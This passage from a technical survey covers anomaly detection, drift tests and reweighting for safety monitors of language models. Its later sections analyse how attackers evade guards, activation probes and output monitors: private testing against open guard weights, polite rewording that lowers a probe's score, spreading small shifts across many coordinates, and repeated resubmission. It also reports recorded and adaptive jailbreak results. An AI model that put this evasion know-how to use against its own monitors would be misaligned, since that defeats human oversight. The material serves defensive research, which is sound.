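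Le Lan and Dinh's most dramatic constructions could be called artificial. They accept that people rarely design inputs to mislead density-based detectors, but reply that coordinates always result from choices made for other reasons, such as how a camera records colour. They also discuss a concurrent paper that attributes the detectors' failures to errors in the density models. That paper assumes that normal and anomalous data never overlap, in which case a perfect model would give every anomaly a density of zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even a little Gaussian noise to the data makes the two overlap.

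The argument about continuous coordinates doesn't apply directly to the probability of a text, because an invertible recoding of strings leaves each string's probability unchanged. The probability still depends on which texts the operator treats as identical, though, which creates a similar problem. In continuous spaces, a ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor. But using a ratio requires the operator to specify what anomalies might look like.

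### Typical sets and deep density models

Even in fixed coordinates, the point with the highest density may be unlike normal data. A standard Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates is densest at its mean, but nearly all its samples lie about √4,096, or 64, from the mean, because the much larger volume at that distance outweighs the lower density. This thin shell is an example of a *typical set*. A conversation exactly at the mean would have a d² about 45 standard deviations below average, but a detector that flags only large distances would rate it as the most normal possible.

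This matters for images too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Glow is a *normalising flow*, an invertible network that turns data into a simple distribution such as a Gaussian and computes an exact density from the formula for changing coordinates. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Over 3,072 dimensions, that difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as that of a typical image of the kind it was trained on.

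Two other types of model trained on CIFAR-10 also gave house numbers a higher density. A model trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher density. The formula for a flow's density has one term for the simple distribution and another for how much the network stretches space around the image. The first term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the second was much higher. Flows that stretch space equally everywhere also failed, so the second term can't be the whole cause.

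The model gave house numbers high densities but never generated anything resembling one. This led to *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), which proposed checking whether data belong to the typical set. The test computes the average of −log p over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if this average is too far above or below the average on training data. For one point and a standard Gaussian, the test flags the point when ½|d² − D| exceeds a threshold. The same idea would help a perplexity filter, since text padded with repeated phrases can have suspiciously low perplexity.

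The test detected several of the image collections that simple density thresholds had missed, but its success on the same pair of collections varied greatly between types of model. It can't detect unfamiliar data whose densities match those of normal data. Le Lan and Dinh add that a change of coordinates can also defeat the test, because an invertible map can make the density uniform and every point equally typical.

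Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows largely predict each pixel from its neighbours, for instance by guessing that a pixel surrounded by black is black. This works just as well on unfamiliar images, and especially well on simple ones with large areas of one colour. They also proved that maximising the density of the training data can't by itself prevent a model from giving outliers high density. For any density model and any chosen set of outliers, there is another model that gives the training examples the same density and the outliers an arbitrarily high one.

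They then trained flows on embeddings from an image classifier instead of pixels. The flows trained on house numbers and on celebrity faces now separated familiar from unfamiliar images with AUROCs close to 1. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 was weaker, with an AUROC of 0.73 against house numbers, but it no longer gave house numbers a higher average density than CIFAR-10 images. The embeddings had 1,792 coordinates and the images had 3,072. That reduction can hardly explain such a large improvement, so the type of information in the coordinates mattered more.

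In a later reply, *InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) reports that flows with an attention mechanism can reliably detect outliers, including adversarial attacks, without training on examples of outliers. Such results show that a well-chosen design can overcome the failures on particular image collections. They are consistent with Le Lan and Dinh's argument that success depends on assumptions about which differences matter, because an attention mechanism can supply some of those assumptions.

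### Unsupervised detectors on activations

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) compared many of these methods on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. They fitted detectors to activations from easy Alice prompts, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob prompts among harder questions with new names. This resembles noticing that a policy model has started to reason in an unfamiliar way.

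*Local outlier factor* compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. A *sparse autoencoder* represents an activation vector as a long list of feature values, most of them zero. The table gives average AUROCs across the tasks.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
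| Density under a normalising flow | Not reported | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance on sparse features, ignoring correlations | Not reported | 0.729 |
| Number of active sparse features never seen on trusted prompts | Not reported | 0.737 |

The flow results suggest that density can be misleading on activations too. On addition problems, the flow's density had an AUROC of 0.475, while Mahalanobis distance on the same flow's output reached 0.994. The way flows compute density may not explain the whole gap. The team trained the flow on the original model but fitted the distance to activations from the fine-tuned one, so only the distance could adapt to the changes from fine-tuning.

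The more elaborate representations did not improve on the original activations. The detectors also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new sparse features. On Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five arithmetic tasks, but 0.494 for questions about city populations and 0.528 for judging sentiment. Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on both of those tasks, so there was a difference in behaviour to detect. However, the population test was unusually hard because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice questions and none of the hard ones.

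The detectors' performance depended closely on how far apart the Alice and Bob activations were, measured as the squared distance between the two group averages divided by the total variance over all coordinates. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. For two equally large groups that lie 5 standard deviations apart along one axis, the ratio is about 0.65 with 32 coordinates and 0.006 with 4,096, if every coordinate has the same variance within each group. Adding coordinates can therefore lower the ratio from above 0.1 to below 0.01 even when the distance between the groups stays the same.

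Supervision helps only if it identifies a direction that separates anomalous prompts from trusted ones. On Mistral, a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements detected Bob prompts with an AUROC of 0.642, well below the 0.816 of Mahalanobis distance, which used no misconception labels. Unlabelled test prompts were more useful. One method gave extra weight to directions in which the test activations varied more than the trusted ones, which raised AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. However, Bob prompts were common in the test data, and such a direction would be much harder to find if only one conversation in a thousand were anomalous.

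## How dimensionality affects the comparison of old and new traffic

A change too small to notice in one conversation can be obvious in the average of a thousand, so window tests can find shifts that single-conversation detectors miss. But as with single conversations, a test on thousands of coordinates can fail to detect a change in a few of them. A change in many of them is easy to detect but can leave so little overlap between old and new traffic that the operator can't use old data to readjust the monitor.

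### How MMD compares two windows

MMD starts with a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is

MMD² = A(old, old) + A(new, new) − 2 A(old, new),

where A is the average kernel value over all pairs of different conversations from the two windows named. If both windows come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to 0.

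Suppose the vectors have one coordinate, with old conversations at 0 and 1 and new ones at 3 and 4. With σ = 1, the pair within each window scores 0.607 and the pairs across windows average 0.039, so MMD² is 1.13. With σ = 0.1, every pair scores almost 0, so MMD² is also almost 0. With σ = 100, every pair scores almost 1, so MMD² is 0.00085.

A tiny MMD² can still be significant, because a wide bandwidth also shrinks its random variation. To set the threshold, the operator pools the two windows, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes MMD² for each split. The test raises an alarm if the original MMD² exceeds, say, 95% of the values from the random splits. The main drawback of a very wide bandwidth is that the test compares little more than the two windows' averages, so it can miss a change that leaves the average unchanged.

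Most people use the *median heuristic*, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of vectors. Leong used it for the guard embeddings, and the deployment monitor in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses it too.

### Why power can fall with dimension

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real change. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) explains that a test based on MMD can lose power as coordinates are added, because the true MMD can shrink and become harder to tell from zero. This can happen even though the error in an estimate of MMD shrinks as the windows grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, which some people took to mean that the test works well in high dimensions.

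Simulations can support either view, depending on the change they simulate. Suppose old traffic follows a Gaussian with D independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean of every coordinate moves by 1, each extra coordinate adds evidence. If only one coordinate moves, the others add only noise. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence fixed as D grows, which moving a single coordinate does. With a bandwidth on the scale of the median heuristic, a shift of δ along that coordinate then gives

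MMD² ≈ δ² / (e (D + 2)).

In their simulations, as D grew, power fell at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic did best for Gaussian data, but wider bandwidths did better for Laplace data with a matching kernel.

Adding coordinates can greatly reduce a test's ability to detect a change. For Gaussian data with many coordinates, MMD with the median heuristic is close to a simple comparison of means. Suppose one coordinate moves by one standard deviation, each window holds 100 conversations, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. A comparison of means detects the change more than 99% of the time with 32 coordinates, but only about 14% of the time with 4,096. Raising the detection rate above 99% with 4,096 coordinates would take roughly 800 conversations per window.

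This result assumes a fixed divergence, which means that the extra coordinates carry no information about the change. A longer embedding may preserve differences that a shorter summary loses, so the result doesn't show that an operator should prefer short vectors.

### When long vectors do little harm

These simulated data also vary equally in every direction, while real embeddings vary mostly in a few. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, studied data on a smooth, possibly curved surface with m dimensions inside a much larger space. They proved that the power of a kernel test then depends on m, not on the number of coordinates. For sufficiently smooth distributions, the number of conversations needed grows at most in proportion to

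1 / Δ^(2 + m/4),

where Δ is the squared difference between the old and new densities, added up over the surface. Halving Δ multiplies this number by 16 if m is 8, and by 4,096 if m is 40.

The result also holds with some noise in every coordinate, provided its standard deviation is below roughly σ/√D, which is σ/64 for 4,096 coordinates. A Gaussian kernel uses Euclidean distance, so unlike Mahalanobis distance it gives little weight to directions in which traffic hardly varies. But the combined noise from thousands of such directions can still exceed the bandwidth.

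Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, estimated that newsgroup posts embedded in 384 coordinates have an intrinsic dimension of about 8. But it took 160 principal components to capture 90% of their variance, which suggests that the surface the embeddings lie on is strongly curved. A kernel test on the full vectors could therefore benefit from the low intrinsic dimension, even where using PCA to reduce them to eight coordinates would discard much of the variation.

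### Matching the bandwidth to the change

The median heuristic can fail badly when a change is local. Kaleche made windows of embeddings less diverse, then restored their original mean and covariance. On these windows, MMD had an AUROC of 0.60 with the median heuristic's bandwidth and 1.00 with a quarter of it or less.

*Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), by contrast, cites a finding that power doesn't depend on the bandwidth once it exceeds the median distance. Both results can be true if that finding concerns shifts in the mean, which a wide kernel can detect. An experiment in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) supports this reading. It tested whether two sets of points differed by more than a permitted amount. The excess came from their spread, while the gap between their means stayed the same. MMD had a power of 90% at 0.3 times the median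 bandwidth, 33% at the median and 4% at twice the median.

To find out which bandwidth works best, Kaleche replaced a small share of each window with a tight cluster of known radius ε and tried 24 bandwidths. Over 26 runs with two embedding models and two collections of text, the best bandwidth was a median of 1.12 times ε. The middle half of the ratios lay between 1.01 and 1.52, but the full range was 0.65 to 4.07. Some runs had two peaks, one at a bandwidth near ε and another near the median distance between points, and which peak was higher depended on random variation.

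This rule requires knowing the scale of the change. Kaleche estimated it by comparing changed windows with normal ones, got estimates 1.6 to 3.0 times too large, and halved them. The resulting bandwidths gave an AUROC of at least 0.95 in both configurations tested. In one, the best bandwidth in the original sweep had reached only 0.83, so these measurements are noisy. An operator waiting for an unknown change has no changed windows to compare, and would do better to run several bandwidths at once and set one threshold for the largest result.

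The paper also contains a proof, which covers a different kind of test. To certify a feature of scale ε that holds a share f of the data, a test built from polynomials of the coordinates needs a degree of at least

log(1/f) / (2ε),

with the data scaled to fit a region of radius about 1. For 5% of the data and ε = 0.1, that is 15. Means have degree 1 and covariances degree 2, so a monitor that tracks only those can miss a small cluster entirely. The bound doesn't guarantee that degree 15 is enough, and it doesn't apply to MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which isn't a polynomial. Kaleche has numerical evidence that Gaussians of a suitable width come close to the bound, which suggested the bandwidth rule, but support for the rule itself comes from the 26 runs.

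### Reweighting old calibration data

After an alarm, the operator needs to know whether the monitor's threshold still works. Labelling new conversations would answer this but takes time. The alternative is to reweight the old labelled data by the *density ratio*,

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is how much more likely a conversation x is in new traffic than in old.

Suppose 90% of a service's safe conversations are about recipes and 10% are about code, and its guard wrongly flags 0.5% of the recipe conversations and 5.5% of the code conversations. The overall false positive rate is 1%. If traffic then becomes half recipes and half code, the operator can reweight the old conversations to match, giving each recipe conversation a weight of 5/9 and each code conversation a weight of 5. The weighted false positive rate is 3%, so the operator can raise the threshold without labelling anything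 new. This assumes *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input doesn't.

In practice, the operator has to estimate w. A common method is to train a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives x a probability c of being new, then w = c / (1 − c). When c is close to 1, small errors in c can cause huge errors in w. The weight is 99 at c = 0.99 but 9,999 at c = 0.9999. *KMM-CP* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why the method can fail where new traffic is common and old traffic is rare. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of evaluating such ratios in high dimensions has limited the practical use of reweighting methods.

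*Clipping* the weights to a fixed range stops a few conversations from dominating. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) combines an upper limit with a slightly stricter target to restore statistical guarantees. Operators can also check the *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

With 300 equal weights, the effective sample size is 300. If one weight is 100 and the other 299 are 1, it falls to about 15 because the result depends heavily on one conversation. But Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula uses only the weights, so the effective sample size can be high even when the estimate has a large bias.

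### Weights that look healthy and do nothing

Leong encountered this problem with four safety classifiers. For each prompt, his system produced a set of plausible labels (safe, unsafe or both). It aimed for 90% *coverage*, the share of prompts whose set includes the true label. The system set its cut-off using 300 labelled old prompts and abstained unless exactly one label qualified. On jailbreaks from public collections, coverage with Llama Guard 3 fell from 89% to 54%.

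Leong then estimated density ratios by logistic regression on the embeddings and clipped them to between 0.1 and 10. For Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation, the regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave each old prompt almost no chance of being new, so the weights were close to zero and clipping raised them all to 0.1. The effective sample size was

(300 × 0.1)² / (300 × 0.1²) = 300,

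the highest possible value. Yet 300 equal weights leave the old data exactly as they were. Coverage did rise by up to 10 percentage points, at least partly because the system gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1. Against old weights of 0.1, this moved the cut-off from the 90.3rd to the 93.0th percentile of the old data.

The fourth classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, was mostly unaffected by the problem. On paraphrased harmful requests, its effective sample size was 46, and reweighting raised coverage from 0.395 to 0.785.

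Leong next used PCA to shorten the embeddings before estimating the ratios. These are the results on the public jailbreaks:

| Coordinates kept | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| All (4,096 or 3,584) | ESS 300, coverage 0.555 | ESS 300, coverage 0.690 |
| 128 | Weights collapse again | Weights collapse again |
| 64 | ESS 135 | ESS 300 |
| 32 | ESS 19.6, coverage 0.885 | ESS 85.0, coverage 0.895 |

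The effective sample size was much lower when reweighting had an effect. ShieldGemma's gain also appears overstated here. Leong's main results imply that its coverage was 0.690 with no weights and 0.765 with the collapsed weights, so PCA improved on the collapsed weights by about 13 points, not 20.5.

### Chance separation and real separation

With enough coordinates, a linear classifier can separate almost any two small groups of points, even if they come from the same distribution. To check for this, Leong split old Text-Moderation embeddings at random into groups of 300 and 200 and trained the same kind of classifier to tell them apart. It classified 94% of its training data correctly, but its AUROC on held-out data was 0.53, close to chance. Clipping raised 30% of the weights to 0.1, and the effective sample size was 147. After PCA to eight coordinates, clipping raised none of the weights,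 and the effective sample size was 277. The effective sample size should be high in this test because there is no shift between the groups to adjust for.

DeBERTa's embeddings also have 768 coordinates, but their weights didn't collapse in this control, so dimensionality alone doesn't explain the failure. Leong couldn't run the control on Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. If the regression used about 500 prompts, as in the control, chance probably can't explain these two models' failure at 128 coordinates, because a linear classifier can almost never separate that many randomly labelled points in 128 dimensions. The old and new prompts probably lay in different regions of the embedding space.

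That is likely given the design, because every old prompt in the calibration set was harmless and every new one was labelled harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. Reweighting harmless prompts can't show how often a guard misses harmful ones. Coverage may also have risen only because the system included both labels more often, which would make it abstain. Leong didn't measure how often this happened, and tested the effect of PCA on coverage only for the public jailbreaks. The collapse of the weights is therefore much better established than the recovery after PCA.

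### Detecting a change and estimating it

A test for change can use any difference between old and new traffic, but reweighting requires old conversations that resemble the new ones. Suppose D independent coordinates each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows how well an ideal classifier could tell old conversations from new, and how many new conversations would be as informative as 300 old ones with perfectly accurate weights. The last column uses the approximation n / (1 + Var(w)), which Elvira and colleagues examine and which here equals 300 e^(−D/100).

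| Coordinates | AUROC for old against new | Worth of 300 old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.66 | 218 |
| 128 | 0.79 | 83 |
| 512 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | Practically 0 |

With 4,096 coordinates, small individual shifts add up to a change that is easy to detect. They also leave almost nothing in the old data that resembles the new traffic, so reweighting the old data won't work, even with a better estimator. Leong's results are consistent with easy detection, since MMD detected every shift he tried on the embeddings of these classifiers. A harmless change in formatting may also move enough coordinates to set off an alarm.

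PCA restores some overlap by ignoring differences between old and new traffic. The weights are then useful only if the ignored differences have little to do with the guard's mistakes. Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, separate the two sources of error in such estimates, which are inaccurate density ratios and a representation that leaves out relevant information. They estimate the ratios from a model's sorted output scores instead of its embeddings. In tests on corrupted photographs with two image classifiers, this gave better estimates of how often the correct label was missing from a classifier's top few guesses.

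They also found that improving the weights on average can make the final estimate worse. The estimated error rate is the share of total weight on the old examples the model got wrong, so a correction that improves the weights of most examples can still distort that share.

Their estimates still tended to be too low. A classifier can confidently misclassify a corrupted image, and its scores then make the image look like an easy one from the old data. A guard could fail in the same way by giving a new kind of harmful conversation a score near zero. Weights based on its scores would make that conversation look like ordinary safe traffic, and the operator would have to label some new conversations to discover the mistake.

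## How easily an attacker can evade each monitor

In most of the tests described so far, nobody was trying to evade the monitor. An attacker looks for inputs that get a harmful response without raising an alarm, and a monitor that works well on ordinary traffic may work badly on those. Some tests use *recorded* attacks, which were made without knowledge of the monitor and are run through it afterwards. An *adaptive* attack is designed using knowledge of the monitor or feedback from it. Recorded attacks can show that a monitor fails, but they can't show that it would stop someone who knows about it.

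### What an attacker knows

An attacker who sees only responses has to find a way past the monitor by trial and error. The attacker can tell that an attempt failed, but not whether the monitor stopped it or the policy model refused. Each attempt also gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker and close the account.

An attacker who holds the guard's weights can test prompts in private and send only those that pass, so the operator never sees the failures. This threat is realistic because many operators use guards that anyone can download. Leong found that fine-tuned safety classifiers resisted attackers without the weights fairly well. Recorded jailbreak templates succeeded 1% of the time, and an automated attacker that revised its prompts on a reduced budget succeeded 3.3% of the time. He concludes that attacks computed from the classifier's weights are the main threat he could demonstrate,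 though he did not test several other kinds of attack.

An attacker who has the policy model's weights can compute its activations, but can also run the model without a monitor. They have reason to evade the operator's probe only if the deployed copy offers something a private copy doesn't, such as access to a company's files. This is true of an attacker who hides instructions in a document that a company's agent will read. The operator can keep the probe secret even when the model's weights are public, but secrecy offers limited protection if a probe the attacker trains on similar data makes similar mistakes.

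Training that rewards low monitor scores can also teach the policy model to evade the monitor. The other attackers can only choose inputs, but training changes the activations and responses that a given input produces.

| What the monitor reads | What an attacker needs to test an attack in private | What must stay intact for the attack to work |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | The reference model or frequency table | The policy model's understanding of the request |
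| Guard scores or embeddings | The guard's weights | The policy model's understanding of the request |
| Activations | The policy model's weights and the probe | The computation that produces the harmful response |
| Outputs | A copy of the monitor and responses to test on it | A response the attacker can use, or a command that does the damage |

To predict exactly whether an input will trigger an alarm, the attacker would also need the threshold and, for an anomaly detector, the mean and covariance that the operator fitted to private traffic.

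### Must an attack leave a trace in the activations?

The main argument for monitoring activations is that a successful attack has to leave the policy model able to do the harmful task. Part of this argument is certain, because the later layers compute the next-token probabilities from the activations at the probed layer. Two conversations with identical activations there would get identical probabilities, so an attack that makes the model start a harmful answer must produce different activations from any conversation in which the model would start differently.

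A guard has no such connection to the response, so an enciphered request can look harmless to it and still get an answer.

An attack that changes a model's answer also changes its activations, but a probe may not recognise the change as harmful. Activations also differ between two harmless conversations with different answers. A probe uses only the directions that separated harmful from harmless examples in its training data, and the harmful task may not depend on those directions.

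Suppose one coordinate measures how strongly the model represents writing malware, and another measures how hostile the wording is. Harmless training examples centre on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (3, 3), because people who asked for malware also tended to be hostile. If both coordinates vary equally and independently within each group, the best linear probe adds them and flags totals above 3. A polite request for the same malware might lie at (3, −1). Its total is 2, so the probe misses it, even though its malware coordinate is still 3. A probe that used only the malware coordinate, with a threshold of 1.5, would catch it.

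Fomin's results suggest that real probes do pick up such incidental features, since a classifier could usually identify from a prompt's activations which dataset it came from. A builder could check a probe for this problem by shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction and measuring whether the model gets worse at the harmful task. If it doesn't, an attack may be able to lower the probe's score without making the model worse at that task.

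For some properties, an attack can't succeed without lowering the monitor's score. For example, a jailbreak works by stopping the model from refusing, so a probe trained to predict refusals should give successful jailbreaks low scores.

Dual-use tasks raise a further difficulty because an attack can use the same commands as legitimate work, such as those for overwriting a database. The attack has to leave a trace, but legitimate work can leave the same one, and a convincing cover story may remove any other evidence that would distinguish the two. In the simulated billing session, Alfano and colleagues report that the Iris probe flagged both the request to overwrite the accounting database and the agent's response despite the cover story, while Kimi K3, reading the text, flagged neither. The team chose this single example to illustrate the probe, so it shows only that such detection is possible.

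### What a harmful output has to contain

An attacker who evades an output monitor by removing the harm from the output has failed. Instructions for a weapon have to reach the user in a form the user can understand, and a command meant to destroy a database has to destroy it when it runs. Unlike the corresponding argument above, this one doesn't depend on the model's internal geometry.

A monitor can miss a harmful response because the response only has to be usable by the attacker, who may have information the monitor lacks, such as how to read a riddle. An attacker can also collect pieces of an answer over several conversations, none of which contains enough to justify an alarm. Commands are harder to disguise because a computer eventually has to carry them out, but the monitor may still lack the information to determine whether the user had permission.

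A monitor may fail to recognise harm even when the harm is visible. In the main Iris test, at the 5% setting, Kimi K3 caught 84.9% of harmful user requests but only 67.5% of the chunks in which the agent gave harmful help. The Iris probe caught 94.7% of the requests and 92.4% of the chunks. The test used recorded sessions, so the gap in Kimi K3's results appeared even though no one was trying to evade the monitor.

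The argument also applies only to the content that does the harm. It doesn't apply to a monitor on the entropy of next-token probabilities, because entropy can be as low for a harmful answer as for a harmless one. It doesn't fully apply to visible reasoning either, since a model may be able to leave its plan out.

### Why more dimensions can give an attacker more room

Small changes to many coordinates of a long vector can add up to a large change in a probe's score. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to D independent coordinates, and that each coordinate and the score have a standard deviation of 1. If every coordinate moves by η in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by η√D. Lowering it by 5 therefore takes a change of only 5/√D in each coordinate.

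Like the single-axis anomaly discussed earlier, this change adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, so an anomaly detector is also less likely to flag it when D is large.

| Coordinates | Change needed in each, in standard deviations | Increase in squared Mahalanobis distance, in its standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 5,120 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

These figures assume that the attacker can set each coordinate freely. Someone using a language model can change only the text, which moves many coordinates together, and the changed text must still get the model to do the task. The table shows how hard it would be to notice a small evasive change, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could find one.

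Giving the monitor a shorter vector isn't enough to solve this. The Iris probe rescales a token's 5,120 activations and computes 64 features from 64 weighted sums of them. The rescaled activations can therefore change in at least 5,056 independent directions without changing any feature, and the policy model can still use those directions. A detector on the full vector would cover them, but it would have the weakness in the table's last row. The probe does have one advantage over a monitor that reads a single vector per conversation, because an attack has to keep the probe's score below the threshold at every token.

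### What the theory of adversarial examples implies

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting an attack is, in one precise sense, nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, even though the monitor only has to notice that something is wrong.

His detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. A guard combined with an anomaly detector fits this description if an alarm counts as a rejection. The detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original inputs correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε.

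Tramèr converts any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. When an altered input is within ε/2 of an original that the detector labels correctly, the search always succeeds because the original is in range. Any other accepted input it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so the detector's label for that input is also correct.

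The proof also works in reverse, so letting a classifier reject inputs at most doubles the distance at which it can be robust. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long to run on a real network, so a robust detector doesn't provide a practical robust classifier. Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be surprising, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data rather than computation limits robustness, and his construction needs no extra data.

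Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors for altered images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The results for one detector for small colour photographs implied 75% accuracy against alterations of a size at which the best known classifier managed 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most developers tested only fixed attacks and assumed the results would hold for all attacks. Researchers later broke many of these detectors completely. This is strong evidence that testing a monitor only on fixed attacks can make it look much safer than it is.

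The theorem doesn't show that detection is impossible. It also requires a true measure of distance, in which going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Tramèr notes that this excludes attacks that place a patch on an image, because the size of a patch isn't such a measure. The number of word changes between two texts does qualify, but it doesn't measure meaning well, since a jailbreak can replace nearly every word and keep the same purpose. The bomb and cake prompts differ by only one word, so no monitor can be robust to every one-word change to both.

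For language models, the theorem is most useful as a warning about monitors that combine a guard with an anomaly detector. If such a monitor caught every harmful request altered by up to ten word changes, and also labelled the originals correctly, its developers would have the basis for a classifier that withstands five word changes without an anomaly detector. An operator should therefore be suspicious of a detector that seems to fix the guard's weaknesses easily.

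### Recorded attacks on activation probes

Alfano and colleagues tested the Iris probe on jailbreaks that had already worked by replaying attacks from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had adapted its attacks to the Beam model's existing defences but had received no feedback from the probe, so they count as recorded attacks in this test. Of all Shade's attempts, 8.27% had succeeded. At its 5% setting, the probe caught about 93% of these successful attacks, leaving 0.56% of all attempts both successful and unflagged.

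The results look less reassuring when grouped by the harmful behaviour Shade was trying to produce. Before monitoring, 77 of the 88 behaviours had at least one successful attack. With the probe, 16 still had at least one successful attack that went unflagged. Those 16 behaviours matter more than the 93% to an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one attack to work.

The team counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it by the end of the response, so the operator would have to hold back any harmful text until then. The probe's training data included other sessions from Gray Swan, which may have made Shade's attacks easier to detect than another attacker's. On Gray Swan sessions kept out of training, the probe caught 89.8% of the harmful ones but also flagged 19.3% of the harmless ones. The standard error on that false-positive rate was almost nine percentage points.

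*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares probes and prompted language models on the same two sets of attacks. The first set applied publicly known jailbreaks to harmful requests. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 431 disguised requests, and the team used an automated judge to confirm that the responses were harmful. The paper calls the second set "adaptive", but every monitor faced the same fixed prompts, so both sets are included here.

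| Monitor | Public jailbreaks missed | Disguised requests missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Same design, tuned for fewer false alarms | 7.7% | 69.6% | 0.2% |
| Same design, highest single token at test time | 3.6% | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The selected probe missed fewer public jailbreaks than either language model, but it missed about twice as many disguised requests as Flash. Changing only how the probe combined its token scores nearly eliminated that difference, so the activations alone can't explain it. The test doesn't show that either representation is generally harder to evade.

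The disguised requests may also have been harder for some monitors to catch. The team used an automated search to improve the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the search rewarded prompts that both got past a monitor and drew a harmful response. A monitor similar to the one used in the search would be at a disadvantage.

### An attacker that learns from the monitor

The Gemini team also ran an adaptive test in which an attacking model had up to ten turns at each of 100 harmful requests. The team repeated this 20 times per request. After each turn, the attacker received feedback on whether its prompt had passed the monitor and whether the response was harmful.

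The attacker succeeded less often over ten turns with feedback than it would have with ten independent first attempts. Showing it examples of successes and failures from other runs gave it only a negligible advantage over independent attempts.

A single attempt got past both the monitor and the policy model's own training about 20% of the time, and improving the attacker's instructions raised this to 26%. If every request had a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the average chance over ten attempts would be lower, but repetition still works well enough that an attacker doesn't need to learn much. The team concludes that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. It also warns against choosing at random between monitoring rules, since an attacker could resubmit a prompt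 until it got through.

Better attackers do seem to gain from adapting. Alfano and colleagues built an automated attacker to generate training data. It got Beam to pursue 84% of 100 harmful objectives within 256 queries each, compared with 54% for an older automated method. It reached 50% within 30 queries, while the older method needed 131. Both attacks adapted to Beam, but the experiment didn't test whether either could learn to evade the Iris probe.

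In tests of the other spaces, Boreiko and colleagues' adapted attack succeeded on most requests despite a perplexity filter, and human attackers found very few serious vulnerabilities in the classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built to read prompts and responses together. The attackers had different knowledge and goals, so these results can't be used to rank the spaces by how easily their monitors are evaded.

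### When a window test watches the score under attack

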